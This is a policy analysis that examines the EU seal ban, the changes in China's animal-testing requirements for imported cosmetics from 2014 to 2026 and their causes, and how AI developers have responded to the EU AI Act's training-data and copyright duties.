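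Canada kept its rules after the reward of a European market disappeared. Lafrance still described the three steps as compulsory in 2017, and the Government of Canada last amended the regulations in November 2018. Domestic opinion, veterinary advice or inertia can evidently keep a rule in place without that market. Canada's spending followed the EU's actual conditions more closely. The EU rewarded proof of who had hunted the seals, and in 2015 Canada committed $5.7 million over five years to a programme that would, among other things, certify that Indigenous communities had harvested seal products.

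Supporters of the ban can reply that it spared some seals from being hunted at all. How much this outweighs the lost incentive depends on how many it spared. If the ban caused about 10% of the decline in the catch, it spared about 20,000 seals a year, and without it hunters would have taken about 89,000 a year in 2011 to 2013 instead of 69,000. A conditional ban that left the catch at 89,000 would then have had to lower the share of bad deaths by about 22% to prevent as many bad deaths. If the ban caused between 5% and 25% of the decline, the required reduction ranges from 12% to 42%.

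These percentages are the same whatever share of seals hunters killed badly, but they would have been harder to achieve if that share was small. If 42% of seals died badly, checks that sealers actually carried out could plausibly have cut that share by a fifth. If only 2% did, sealers had already stopped making most of the mistakes that were easy to avoid, and a further cut would have required better shooting in wind and swell. A conditional ban also might not have improved killing at all. COWI itself found it difficult to establish a clear link between trade measures and better treatment of the hunted animals, and a government might have met the criteria on paper while its crews carried on as before.

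The calculation counts only bad deaths. Many people who answered the Commission's consultation objected to killing seals at all. For them, every seal spared matters and a quicker death is a poor substitute, so the unconditional ban was the better law even if it did nothing for the seals that hunters still killed. For people who accept hunting but not cruelty, the EU gave up a chance to make tens of thousands of deaths a year less cruel in exchange for a fairly small reduction in the number of seals killed.

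## What China's cosmetics rules required before and after 2021

Since May 2021, foreign companies have been able to sell ordinary shampoo or lipstick in China without animal testing if they supply a safety assessment and a manufacturing certificate from a government authority. Before that, imported products had to be tested on animals to be sold in Chinese shops. China changed its rules in stages between 2014 and 2026, and several of the changes affected only the paperwork.

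### The tests on imported products

Chinese law treats some cosmetics, called special cosmetics, as higher-risk. These include hair dyes, perming products, skin whiteners, sunscreens and products against hair loss, according to *New Chinese Cosmetics Regulation Now In Force* (2021), a summary by the consultancy Exponent. Most other cosmetics are classed as ordinary.

It is unclear when the tests on ordinary cosmetics became compulsory. Instrument Business Outlook, a trade newsletter summarising a New York Times report, dates the requirement to 1990 for special cosmetics and 2012 for ordinary ones. But Humane Society International (HSI), a campaign group, calls the rule for ordinary imports "longstanding", so the 2012 date may apply mainly to products made in China.

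Importers needed a test report from an authorised institute in China, according to BeautySourcing's *How to Comply with Cosmetics Regulations in China*. The report covered the product's chemistry, microbiology and toxicology, and the toxicology tests used animals. HSI assumes that each ordinary import went through three animal studies with at least three rabbits each, or nine rabbits per product.

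### The 2014 exemption for Chinese factories

In December 2013, the China Food and Drug Administration (2013), then the national regulator, changed the procedure for ordinary cosmetics made in China. From 30 June 2014, manufacturers had to file a product's details online before putting it on sale. Provincial officials stopped issuing certificates but had to organise checks on filed products within three months.

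These manufacturers no longer needed animal tests if they had carried out a risk assessment, according to SHINE's *Animal tests for cosmetics targeted*. The European Chamber's *CFDA Reduces Animal Testing for Cosmetics* (2013) reported that the exemption did not cover special cosmetics or any imports. The same notice moved skin whiteners into the special class, which made them ineligible for the exemption.

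The testing requirement depended on where a product was made, so a foreign brand could avoid the tests by manufacturing in China. Insurance Journal (2013) suggested that the change might let The Body Shop, a British retailer that refused to allow animal testing, into China.

The new rule allowed companies to stop animal testing but did not require them to. Instrument Business Outlook expected some to continue because they lacked the means to test on cell cultures. It also noted that provincial regulators still had to test new products to check the manufacturers' filings.

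### Reforms that left the import tests in place

Foreign brands could also sell online to Chinese shoppers from abroad or from bonded warehouses. China treats such orders largely as personal purchases, outside normal registration and filing, so the seller does not have to submit a toxicology report. Brands that refused animal tests could therefore reach Chinese customers, though not through ordinary shops. New customs rules that apply from 1 December 2026 still leave these sales to separate regulations, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

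In 2016, China accepted its first non-animal method for cosmetics, the 3T3 neutral red uptake test. Laboratory staff expose cultured mouse cells to a substance, some in the dark and some under ultraviolet light, and measure how much of a red dye the cells absorb. Damaged cells absorb less, so a larger drop under the light suggests the substance becomes toxic in sunlight. China accepted the method only for testing chemical ingredients for this effect, so the method did not replace the rabbit tests on imported shampoos.

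From 1 March 2017, a pilot scheme in Shanghai's Pudong district let companies import ordinary cosmetics by filing them instead of waiting for national approval. HSI saw an opportunity for change because a similar filing system had come with the 2014 exemption, but it noted that the procedures announced so far did not mention any change to the animal tests. In 2018 the regulator extended the pilot to ten more free-trade zones, including Guangdong and Tianjin. From 10 November 2018, its successor, the National Medical Products Administration (2018) (NMPA), applied filing to ordinary imports nationwide. Importers could now enter the market faster, but they still had to submit a toxicology report.

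In September 2019, the NMPA (2019) opened the required testing to any laboratory that met its specification, and that November it ended the special status of the designated institutes. The reform may even have caused some extra tests, because companies with products already on the market had a year to complete any tests that the new specification required and their earlier reports lacked, except safety tests on people.

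Brands that avoid animal tests also had to worry about testing after their products went on sale. Even if a company met every rule before launch, an inspector could take its cream off a shelf and send it to an animal laboratory. China began moving away from this practice in 2019, according to Waite (2021), in *China ends mandatory animal testing for a majority of cosmetics*. This gives brands less assurance than a legal ban on such tests would, because a regulator can resume tests it has only stopped using.

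### What an importer must supply to be exempt

China published a new framework law for cosmetics at the end of June 2020, which took effect on 1 January 2021. Detailed rules under the law set the conditions for avoiding animal tests. HBW Insight's *China Releases Cosmetic Safety Assessment Guidelines, Other Draft CSAR Subsidiary Regs* reported that the NMPA released draft guidelines on safety assessment a month after the law was published. According to ChemLinked, a regulatory news service, a November draft of the rules on filing documents reduced the exceptions to the animal-testing exemption from four to three. The final filing rules applied from 1 May 2021.

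Article 33 of the NMPA's *Provisions for Management of Cosmetic Registration and Notification Dossiers* (2021) lets a company leave out the toxicology report for an ordinary cosmetic on two conditions:

1. The manufacturer holds a certificate for its production quality management system, issued by the competent government authority of the country or region where it is located.
2. The product's safety risk assessment fully confirms that the product is safe.

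Three exceptions bring the report back, even if the company has both documents:

- the company markets the product for infants or children;
- the product contains a new ingredient that is still under safety monitoring, which lasts three years;
- the regulator's scoring system has placed the company filing the product, its representative in China or the manufacturer under special supervision.

The company must still supply microbiological and chemical test results. It also needs a safety assessment whether or not it seeks the exemption, so for many importers the certificate is the harder condition to meet.

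Under the provisions, a foreign manufacturer can register with a certificate from an accredited private body, but it needs one from a government authority to be exempt from animal tests. In June 2021, Exponent reported that the UK, France and Germany had set up systems to issue acceptable certificates, but that many countries, including the United States, had not. Even a careful American company could therefore still face animal tests because its government had no such system. The European Commission's abandoned 2008 proposal on seals had the same weakness.

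A company can also lose the exemption when it reorganises production. Every factory that makes a product needs a government certificate. If a company that relied on the safety assessment alone adds a factory without a certificate, it must submit toxicology data for a product already on sale.

### What changed from 2024 to 2026

Companies could at first file a simplified safety assessment, but Shanghai's drug regulator reports that it oversaw the introduction of the full version in 2025.

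The exemption has widened. In November 2025 the NMPA issued a programme of 24 reforms, described in China Beauty Expo's *China Finalizes 24 Cosmetics Reform Measures to Advance Beauty Industry*. On 31 March 2026 it published draft rules to carry out some of them, according to ChemLinked's *China NMPA Proposes Major Reforms to Streamline Cosmetics Registration and Notification*. The final announcement took effect on 29 July 2026, the day the NMPA issued it.

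CIRS Group's *Major Update! China NMPA Releases Eight Major Matters Concerning Cosmetic Registration* (2026) translates the text, which extends the exemption to three kinds of special cosmetics: perming products, non-oxidative hair dyes, and whitening products that only cover the skin. It also extends the exemption to ordinary cosmetics with new ingredients, except those for children. The exemption still requires a government certificate and a convincing safety assessment. The NMPA's reviewers can add to the list through technical guidelines, without a new announcement.

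The table shows when an importer selling through ordinary channels must submit a toxicology report. "Exempt" means exempt if the company has both documents.

| Imported product | Before May 2021 | From May 2021 | From 29 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shampoo, make-up or perfume | Required | Exempt | Exempt |
| Ordinary product with a new ingredient under monitoring | Required | Required | Exempt |
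| Perms, non-oxidative hair dyes, whiteners that only cover the skin | Required | Required | Exempt |
| Ordinary product for children | Required | Required | Required |
| Sunscreens, oxidative hair dyes, products against hair loss, other whiteners | Required | Required | Required |

The 2026 announcement does not mention firms under special supervision. It overrides earlier rules only where they conflict with it, so the exception for these firms presumably still applies to ordinary cosmetics.

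Companies can also now share test reports between similar products of the same brand if the products differ only in a few respects, such as colour, fragrance and thickener. A company can test one lipstick shade and use the report for the others, which reduces testing even if the company does not qualify for the exemption.

New ingredients go through a separate review. New preservatives, sunscreen agents, colourants, hair dyes and whitening agents must be registered, according to the English text of the rules published by CFDI, the regulator's inspection centre. Cosmetics & Toiletries reported that in 2021 companies could already use alternative methods for new ingredients if they showed that the method accurately predicted the harm in question. Revised rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 put more weight on existing safety data and on avoiding repeat tests, according to *China Continues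 to Reform Its Cosmetics Regulatory Framework* by the law firm Keller and Heckman. The firm adds that companies may use alternative methods accepted by internationally recognised authorities.

China will also have a mandatory national safety standard for cosmetics from 1 January 2028. According to China Daily's *Stringent standard set for cosmetics* (2026), it limits microbes and substances such as lead and mercury, with stricter microbial limits for children's products. It concerns what a product contains and does not appear to alter the exemption.

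### One shampoo and one sunscreen

In 2013, the importer of a British-made shampoo for adults with no new ingredients, for example, had to apply for national approval and send samples to an authorised Chinese institute for tests that, on HSI's assumptions, used nine rabbits. The 2014 exemption applied only if the company that made the shampoo moved production to China. The company could file the shampoo through Shanghai from March 2017 and through a nationwide system from November 2018, but the rabbit tests were still required. Since May 2021, it has been able to submit a British government certificate and a safety assessment instead of the rabbit tests.

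In CIRS Group's *Interpretation on Matters Concerning Cosmetic Registration and Filing by China NMPA*, the regulator explains that the 2026 exemption requires an assessment of the ingredients and any risky substances in them, the product's stability, how well the preservatives work, and whether the packaging reacts with the contents. If the company sold the same formula as a baby shampoo, it would have to submit a toxicology report again.

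The rules have eased much less for a sunscreen from the same factory. It was in the special class in 2013 and still is, so the 2014 exemption, the move to filing and the 2021 exemption did not apply to it. The importer must register it, prove its effect in tests on people and submit a toxicology report, whatever certificate the factory holds. The July 2026 announcement did not add sunscreens to the exemption. It mainly helps companies that sell the same sunscreen in several tints, which may now be able to test one tint and use the report for the others. Any new ultraviolet filter in the sunscreen also needs its own registration.

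Both products could reach Chinese customers through cross-border online sales without going through these procedures. That is still the more realistic route for the sunscreen if a brand rejects animal tests.

### How many animals, and how many exemptions

HSI estimated that pre-market tests of ordinary imports used as many as 83,853 animals in 2015. It multiplied the 9,317 new products that China officially approved that year by three studies per product and an assumed three rabbits per study. Although HSI wrote "as many as", three rabbits is its minimum for each study, so the true figure could be higher. It could also be lower if laboratories used the same animals for more than one study or tested only some shades of a lipstick. The estimate excludes special cosmetics.

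SHINE's figure of about 100,000 animals a year covers all cosmetics testing in China before the 2014 exemption. It is hard to reconcile with HSI's estimate. If ordinary imports had also used about 84,000 animals a year before 2014, only 16,000 would remain for everything else. At nine rabbits per product, that would cover about 1,800 products, which seems too few for all special cosmetics and all ordinary products made in China. At least one of the two figures is probably far too high or too low.

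There is even less evidence on what happened after 2021. Shanghai's drug regulator recorded 6,691 first filings of imported ordinary cosmetics in 2025 and had 35,312 such products on file at the end of the year. These counts do not separate companies that used the exemption from those that submitted a toxicology report. The exemption could have spared up to about 60,000 rabbits in Shanghai that year if every newly filed product would otherwise have needed nine, but far fewer if few importers had the right certificate. No national count of exemptions seems to be public.

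Companies appear interested in the alternatives. Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, reported in October that the cosmetics group Chando planned to use its experience with laboratory-grown skin models to assess new ingredients. An official of the industry association told the agency that fewer animal tests would free money for research. Both the company and the association have a stake in the reforms, and neither said how many tests had been avoided.

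Tests on ingredients could offset some of the saving. China approved only 14 new cosmetic ingredients in the more than 30 years before 2021, but registrations and filings have grown rapidly since, rising almost 90% in 2025, according to Shen (2026) in the People's Daily. Some of the safety data for these ingredients may come from animals, so a brand may sell a shampoo that no Chinese laboratory tested on rabbits while its supplier commissions animal tests on an ingredient in it. Cisema's *China Expands Animal Testing Data Exemptions* (2026) warns that meeting China's conditions does not guarantee cruelty-free certification, which often has broader requirements. HSI says certification schemes generally also expect companies to monitor their ingredient suppliers.

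## Why China relaxed mandatory animal testing

China probably stopped requiring animal tests for most imported cosmetics mainly because it was moving from approving products before sale to holding companies responsible for them and checking them later. European companies and governments that wanted to sell more in China also pushed for the change. The EU's cosmetics ban put little direct pressure on the Chinese government, because companies could comply with it and still sell in China.

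### What the ban could cost China

The EU ban posed little threat to Chinese exports because Chinese rules mostly did not keep Chinese products out of Europe. Cosmetics made in China only for export did not need Chinese animal tests, so a manufacturer in Guangdong could supply European shops without testing on animals. European companies could also sell in both China and the EU if they did not rely on Chinese animal tests to prove safety in the EU, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2016.

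Animal-rights groups saw this as an unintended loophole, according to *U.S. Or China?*, an article in the trade newsletter The Rose Sheet. A draft American law, the Humane Cosmetics Act, seemed likely to close the same loophole in the United States. It would have barred products and ingredients tested on animals for cosmetics anywhere in the world, so a multinational might have had to choose between the American and Chinese markets. The EU did not force such a choice, and many companies sold in both the EU and China. In February 2023, PersonalCareInsights' *Animal testing for cosmetics* reported that some brands still sold in countries that required animal tests, notably China.

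Until June 2014, a Chinese company that sold the same cream at home and in Europe had to test it on animals for the home market. Until the 2016 ruling, the company could not be sure that the EU would accept a cream tested this way. This risk may have influenced China's 2014 decision to exempt domestic products from mandatory testing.

The timing is consistent with the EU ban having influenced China. Before the EU completed the ban, activists were already citing it as one of the pressures on China, according to The Rose Sheet's *China Feeling Global Squeeze To Adopt Non-Animal Tests*. A week after the ban was complete, a technical centre of Guangdong's import and export inspection service held a workshop in Guangzhou on alternatives to animal tests. CIRS Group began its invitation with the EU ban, predicted that the trend would spread worldwide and asked what companies should do. An inspection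 official was to explain how to comply with the new EU rules, and another session covered a Chinese delegation's visit to the EU laboratory that validates alternative methods. That November, VegNews' *China to Phase Out Cosmetics Testing on Animals* (2013), citing HSI, reported that Chinese manufacturers would be able to use existing safety data or non-animal tests approved in the EU.

The workshop is good evidence that trade officials in Guangdong took the ban seriously, but weaker evidence about the national drug regulator, the separate agency that wrote the exemption. The expected damage was also small. In the China Daily article *Taking a humane look at cosmetics*, Xu and Zhang (2013) thought the ban was unlikely to immediately affect companies with factories in China, because products tested before it took effect could stay on European shelves.

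European trade pressure may therefore have contributed a little to the 2014 exemption. It can hardly explain the 2021 exemption, which covers goods made abroad and so does nothing to help Chinese companies sell cosmetics in Europe.

### The attraction of the Chinese market

The commercial pressure behind the 2021 reform came mostly from foreign companies that wanted to sell in China. *Analysis on Legality of Cosmetics Regulation in China under WTO/TBT Agreement* (Hsieh 2020), a Taiwanese master's thesis, cites figures from the research firm Euromonitor that rank China as the world's largest cosmetics market from 2018. Retail Insight Network still ranked it second to the United States in 2020, at $76.9 billion. Under either ranking, foreign companies had good reason to want easier access. If this motivated Beijing, foreign companies would probably have lobbied for an exemption for imports,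 with help from their governments.

According to the European Chamber's *Cosmetics Animal Test* (2021), its cosmetics working group had spent 14 years trying to end China's animal testing requirement. That dates the effort to about 2007, six years before the EU completed its ban. The chamber, which represents European businesses in China, made the claim in a series of "advocacy success stories" with the hashtag #BECAUSEOFUS, so it is not a neutral source on its own influence. That it took so long also suggests that lobbying alone was not enough to win the exemption.

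Companies had different reasons to lobby. Multinationals that already sold in China were paying for tests on products they had assessed for Europe without new animal tests. The tests could also embarrass them. According to Retail Insight Network, the campaign group PETA accused several brands in 2012 of calling themselves cruelty-free while paying for animal tests in China. Brands that refused the tests had more to gain, because the exemption would let them sell in ordinary Chinese shops for the first time.

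A statement by the animal protection group ACTAsia, *Animal-testing no longer mandatory in China for imported general-use cosmetics*, traces the reform to a 2017 meeting in Shanghai that included representatives of the Chinese industry. Britain's trade department then met companies certified by Leaping Bunny, a cruelty-free label, to plan a campaign against the testing requirement. The wider reform must have begun before these meetings, because the Chinese regulator had sent a new framework law to the government two years earlier, but the meetings may have helped put imports on the agenda.

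The EU ban probably made this lobbying more united. Every company selling in Europe had to show that its products were safe without new animal tests, so a Chinese test mostly repeated work already done. This resembles the second step in Bradford's theory, in which exporters lobby their own governments, but the documented lobbying in China came mainly from European companies trying to enter the market. There is little sign that Chinese exporters asked Beijing to adopt European methods.

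Foreign lobbying probably helped bring about the import exemption, though it is unclear how much sooner the exemption came because of it. Companies would have wanted cheaper and faster access to China even without the EU's bans.

### The British programme

The British government began working with China's drug regulator on alternatives to animal testing around the beginning of 2014, according to Jenny Yao, who managed projects for the British science and innovation team in Beijing (*First non-animal test method accepted by China*, 2016). In June 2016 the programme brought a vice-minister from the regulator to Britain, and in September it helped run a course on safety assessment for Chinese regulators. China accepted its first non-animal test method that November.

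The British work may well have contributed to that decision, but, as Yao acknowledged, it left the tests on finished products in place.

Yao was open about the commercial aims, which were to give British and European companies access to a Chinese market worth more than £25 billion by changing the rules there, and to help Chinese companies enter Europe through training. BSI's *Cosmetics*, a page by the British standards body about a later UK–China programme, gives the same two reasons. For the Chinese side, it says that alternatives to animal testing will open more export markets because the EU does not accept imports tested on animals. That overstates the ban, but it shows that the EU law could have had an influence without costing China any sales, because British officials could use it as an argument. No Chinese official is on record as having been persuaded by this argument.

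In April 2019 the UK government's *Animal testing required on UK exported cosmetic products into China* listed the requirement as a trade barrier. On 17 June, UK and Chinese ministers agreed to cooperate on alternatives to animal testing for cosmetics and to help exporters meet import rules. The UK government's *UK-China 10th Economic and Financial Dialogue* (2019) lists this among China's promises to expand market access, alongside beef, lamb and pork. The British Chamber of Commerce in China included animal testing among the issues it had raised.

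That agreement came too late to cause the proposal to exempt imports. The consultation notice from China's regulator, the NMPA, is dated 23 May 2019 and asked for comments by 15 June, two days before the ministers met. ChemLinked's *China Imported Cosmetics Will Likely Be Exempt from Mandatory Animal Testing* (2019) reported that the proposal could end the mandatory tests on ordinary imports.

The earlier British work could still have influenced the draft. The 2016 course covered how to judge safety assessments, which Chinese officials would need to know if companies submitted an assessment instead of a test report. Britain therefore probably made the reform easier to carry out, but it is much less clear whether China would have kept the tests without its help.

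### French certificates

France was the first EU country to set up a system to issue the certificates China wanted. In January 2021 its medicines agency opened an online portal where manufacturers could apply for a certificate of good manufacturing practice for €1,400, according to CosmeticsDesign-Asia's *French beauty firms can now qualify to export ‘ordinary’ cosmetics into China* (2021). Patrick O'Quin, president of the French industry federation FEBEA, called this the reward for several years of work with the Chinese authorities.

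But the portal was a response to China's proposal. The 2019 draft had already made the exemption depend on a quality management certificate, according to HBW Insight's *China May Dispense With Animal-Test Requirements For Imported Non-Special-Use Cosmetics*. France opened its portal before the Chinese rules were final.

France may have lobbied for the exemption, but the public documents do not show it. The fact sheets from the two countries' economic dialogues in December 2018 and July 2020 do not mention cosmetics, although they cover matters as specific as infant formula and pig semen. The action plan from President Macron's visit in November 2019 refers to agreements on certification without saying which products they cover (French Embassy in the UK, *France and China agree joint cooperation action plan*, 2019). The two governments did not agree to set up a working group on cosmetics regulation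 until July 2023, according to Caixin's *China and France Make Progress on Financial Cooperation* (2023).

This silence proves little, because regulators can settle technical questions without ministers. According to the 2020 fact sheet, the two sides also left several topics for their next meeting. Still, the evidence supports only the claim that France made the exemption usable for its companies before other governments did so for theirs. China opened the exemption to any country whose authorities issued suitable certificates, so it does not look like a favour to France. Ken Marenus of the Independent Beauty Association said in BeautyMatter's *China’s Animal Testing Regulations* (2021) that American companies were at a disadvantage because the United States had no federal standard for good manufacturing practice in cosmetics.

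### Training by campaigners and scientists

Animal protection groups worked on technical training as well as publicity. HSI says that it and its partners funded teaching materials, practical courses and scientific conferences in China. The Institute for In Vitro Sciences, an American non-profit laboratory, helped organise the Guangzhou workshop. L'Oréal took part in the workshop and developed a version of its artificial skin model, EpiSkin, from the skin cells of Asian donors. It obtained a licence to sell such models in China, according to HBW Insight's *Animal-Test Alternatives Progress In China Despite Regulatory Uncertainty*.

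If a lack of training held China back, training should have led to approvals of new methods and then to the end of the animal tests. But approvals were slow, and China accepted its first method more than three years after the Guangzhou workshop. The 2021 exemption also does not depend on any particular cell-culture test, since companies can submit a safety assessment that draws on existing data. Training in how to assess safety was therefore probably more useful than training in laboratory technique.

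Chinese officials also gained some practical experience from a pilot run by the campaign group Cruelty Free International and the consultancy Knudsen & Co. The pilot, which Chinese authorities supported, guided foreign brands through registration without animal tests, according to HBW Insight's *CFI Announces Gov-Supported Program To Streamline China Entry Without Animal Testing*. The Business of Fashion's *What China’s Beauty Regulation Change Means for Foreign Brands* reported that it had helped a handful of brands enter the market since 2019. The NMPA had already published its draft by May 2019, so the pilot may have reassured officials but can hardly have given them the idea. Training and pilots probably made the exemption more workable, but they do not explain why the government wanted it.

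### What Chinese officials said

The most direct evidence of the government's motives is an interview published in June 2020, in which officials from the Justice Ministry, the market regulator and the NMPA explained why China had replaced its 1989 cosmetics law. They said the old law relied too much on approval before sale and did not make companies responsible enough for their products. In their view, supervision was crude and took too little account of risk, and penalties were too light. They also complained of weak innovation, little-known brands and illegal additives in the Chinese industry.

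Chinese officials presented the new law as part of a government-wide programme to cut approvals, improve supervision and simplify services for business. Companies now assess the safety of their products and are responsible for it, and a filing is complete once they have submitted the documents. The officials wanted to prevent local authorities from turning filing back into an approval process in practice. In return, companies face checks after their products go on sale and much heavier fines.

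The regulator had sent a draft of this law to the State Council, China's cabinet, in June 2015, before the 2017 meeting in Shanghai and the 2019 dialogue with Britain. After two rounds of consultation, which included some companies and trade associations, the State Council approved the text in January 2020.

Testing every new imported shampoo on animals before sale fits poorly with a system of this kind. For domestic products, China switched to filing and ended mandatory tests at the same time, in 2014. But imports still needed the tests for two and a half years after they moved to filing nationwide, so simpler procedures did not automatically end testing. According to ChemLinked's *Two Policy Shifts Towards Animal Testing in China’s Cosmetic Sector* (2020), the industry's biggest question even after the framework law appeared was whether China would soften its position on animal testing.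 Officials still had a choice that lobbying could have influenced.

China kept the tests for sunscreens, most hair dyes and children's products, although the EU ban covers these just as it covers shampoo. These exceptions are roughly what we would expect if the government wanted to stop checking low-risk products and keep a closer watch on the rest. If it had wanted to satisfy Europe or spare animals, it would have had good reason to drop these tests too.

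Later changes support the same conclusion. The NMPA's November 2025 reforms, which led to the wider exemption the following July, aimed to encourage innovation and attract new products from international companies, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to boost cosmetics industry regulation, innovation* (2025). The EU had not introduced a new ban in the meantime that could explain the reforms.

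Trade law may have given China another reason to treat imports equally. WTO rules generally forbid governments to treat imports worse than similar domestic goods. China had treated imported cosmetics worse since its 2014 exemption. Hsieh's thesis examined whether China's cosmetics rules were compatible with the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade. The 2019 draft put domestic and imported ordinary cosmetics under a single filing system, possibly to end the unequal treatment, but administrative convenience would explain the change equally well.

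In the 2020 interview, the officials mentioned neither animal tests nor foreign bans. Their silence is only weak evidence that Europe had no influence, because they were explaining the framework law, whereas the exemption is in the detailed rules that followed, and governments rarely publicize giving in to foreign pressure. Even so, their account fits the long preparation of the law and the exceptions better than the campaigners' account does. China's wider move away from pre-market approval was very probably the main cause of the reform. The evidence is less clear on why the exemption for imports came in 2021 and not, say, in 2018.

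### Chinese brands, online sales and shoppers

China may also have kept the tests for so long because they protected Chinese brands. BeautyMatter's article suggests that keeping foreign brands out reduced competition. If protection was the motive, we would expect the government to open the market once Chinese brands could compete. Chinese brands were doing exceptionally well with local customers by the time the exemption arrived, according to Jing Daily's *Are Cruelty-Free Cosmetics Brands Ready For China?*.

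The protection was far from complete, though. In 2015 Nick Palmer of Cruelty Free International said that China treated a product manufactured in America and bottled in China as Chinese, according to HBW Insight's *China Coming Around To Animal Test Alternatives, Cruelty Free Says*. Retail Insight Network names Dove and Herbal Essences among the brands that began producing in China to avoid the tests. The rule may therefore have attracted factories as well as blocking rivals, which would have given the government another reason to keep it. These benefits might explain why China relaxed the rule almost seven years later for imports than for domestic products, but this is guesswork without testimony from Chinese companies or officials.

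Imported cosmetics sold online did not require the tests, so China may also have relaxed the rule to move these sales into its own shops. The rule also limited duty-free shopping on the island of Hainan, which China was promoting. Until the reform, duty-free shops there could sell only cosmetics that had been tested on animals, according to The Moodie Davitt Report's *Breakthrough for Hainan duty free cosmetics sales*.

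Online sales also weakened the safety argument for the tests, since shoppers were already buying imports sold without them. But brands that could sell online had less need to lobby for access to shops. Lost sales were probably a minor cause at most, and the evidence for their role is circumstantial.

There is little evidence that Chinese consumers caused the change, though ACTAsia says public demand supported it. In an early 2021 survey cited by Retail Insight Network, 38% of Chinese consumers aged 25 to 34 called an ethical supply chain essential when choosing what to buy. But the question was not specifically about animal testing, and the NMPA had proposed the exemption almost two years before the survey.

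### Similar bans in other countries

If the EU ban spread through trade pressure, countries that sold a lot of cosmetics to Europe should have followed first, and their laws should have dealt mainly with tests on their exports.

Moral conviction or the European example explains Israel's import ban better than trade pressure does, because barring imports does not help a country's own companies sell in Europe. The ban on cosmetics, toiletries and detergents tested on animals took effect in January 2013, two months before the EU completed its own, according to the Denver Journal of International Law & Policy (2013). But the EU had set its timetable in 2003, so Israel could still have been following the European plan.

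India banned animal tests for cosmetics in 2014 and extended the ban to imports later that year. Although India acted soon after the EU completed its ban, its cosmetics industry sold mostly at home. South Korea restricted the sale of animal-tested cosmetics from 2017, when China was its largest foreign customer. The Korean law made an exception for tests that an importing country required, so Korean companies could keep meeting China's rules. In that respect, the law fit Korea's trade with China better than its trade with Europe.

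The bans may not have spread far beyond the EU. *The Effects of Domestic Regulation*, a Canadian law journal article, cites a count of more than thirty countries with similar legislation, and also mentions the Brazilian state of São Paulo. If that count includes the 28 countries then in the EU, only a few others had followed.

Evidence from a few countries cannot settle the matter, especially since international campaign groups were active in many of them at once. The timing fits imitation and shared campaigns better than dependence on European customers. Chinese policy was different, because China only stopped requiring animal tests for some products and did not ban them.

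### What the EU ban contributed

Direct trade pressure from the EU ban probably made no significant difference to the 2021 exemption. This is fairly certain because the exemption helped companies selling to China rather than Chinese companies selling to Europe. The ban may have had a small effect on the 2014 exemption for Chinese manufacturers, but this is much less certain because the evidence is mainly the timing and one regional workshop.

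The ban probably helped most by encouraging the growth of non-animal methods. Xu and Zhang wrote that it had forced producers to speed up their research, and the European Commission's *On the animal testing and marketing ban* (2013) included a commitment to support the development and validation of alternatives. By 2021, companies selling in Europe had eight years' experience of assessing new products without new animal tests. This experience made it easier for them to provide the assessment China asked for, and for China to accept it.

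Work on non-animal test methods began before the ban, and the first one that China accepted had been an international guideline since 2004. The EU's long preparations for a ban encouraged this work, but so did the cost of animal tests and their limited ability to predict human reactions. The ban likely helped China's reform by encouraging the development of these methods (moderate confidence), but the size of the effect is unknown.

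The EU also offered an example of a large market that regulated cosmetics without new animal tests, which Chinese regulators could study without adopting its moral position. As part of the British-funded work, Professor Vera Rogiers compared the Chinese and European guidelines on safety assessment in a March 2021 report for BSI. The NMPA had issued its final rules earlier that month, so the report cannot have influenced them, but it suggests that both sides used European practice as a point of reference. Retail Insight Network attributes the reform partly to a Chinese policy of matching international standards.

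The European example therefore plausibly influenced how China replaced the tests more than whether it replaced them. Confidence is low because no Chinese official has publicly credited that example. Without the EU ban, China would probably still have cut back its pre-market approvals, and European companies would still have wanted cheaper access. But fewer would have had a safety assessment ready that did not depend on new animal tests, and China might have exempted their products later or on stricter conditions.

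## How AI developers have responded to market-access rules on training

Some existing rules make market access depend on how a developer trained an AI model or what it discloses about the training. These rules protect copyright and personal data, not animals. Developers have mostly responded by publishing documents, excluding some Europeans' data from training, or temporarily keeping a product out of Europe. No public case clearly shows a developer changing how it trains models worldwide because of such a rule.

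### The AI Act's duties on training

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law lets companies copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access and the rights holder has not opted out, and the policy must include a way to identify and respect opt-outs. Recital 106, in the Act's preamble, applies this duty to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the training took place.

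It is uncertain whether that would hold up in court. Copyright is territorial, so the law that normally applies is that of the country where the copying happens. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) explains that training abroad would fall under that country's rules even if the developer later released the model in Europe. In addition, a preamble guides how judges read a law but creates no duties of its own.

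The provider must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. The European Commission's six-page template asks about public and private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data, and how the company handled opt-outs and illegal content. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a common minimal baseline. The duty also covers open-source models, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025), and a company that substantially modifies someone else's model reports only the data it added.

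A developer can meet the summary duty without changing its training, because the duty only requires it to describe the data. The copyright duty can affect training, since a crawler that respects opt-outs collects fewer pages. But according to the preamble as published in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 108*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, does not check the training data work by work.

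### Who signed the code of practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most advanced models. About 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral (Euronews, 2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also lists Anthropic, but not the Chinese developers DeepSeek and ByteDance.

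Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). xAI, which develops Grok, signed only the safety chapter (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*). Both companies still have to obey the law, but must show compliance in other ways.

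### What developers then published

Both duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. During that first year, the largest developers published almost nothing. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duties began, and Google released Gemini 3 in November, each with only a very brief description of the training data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

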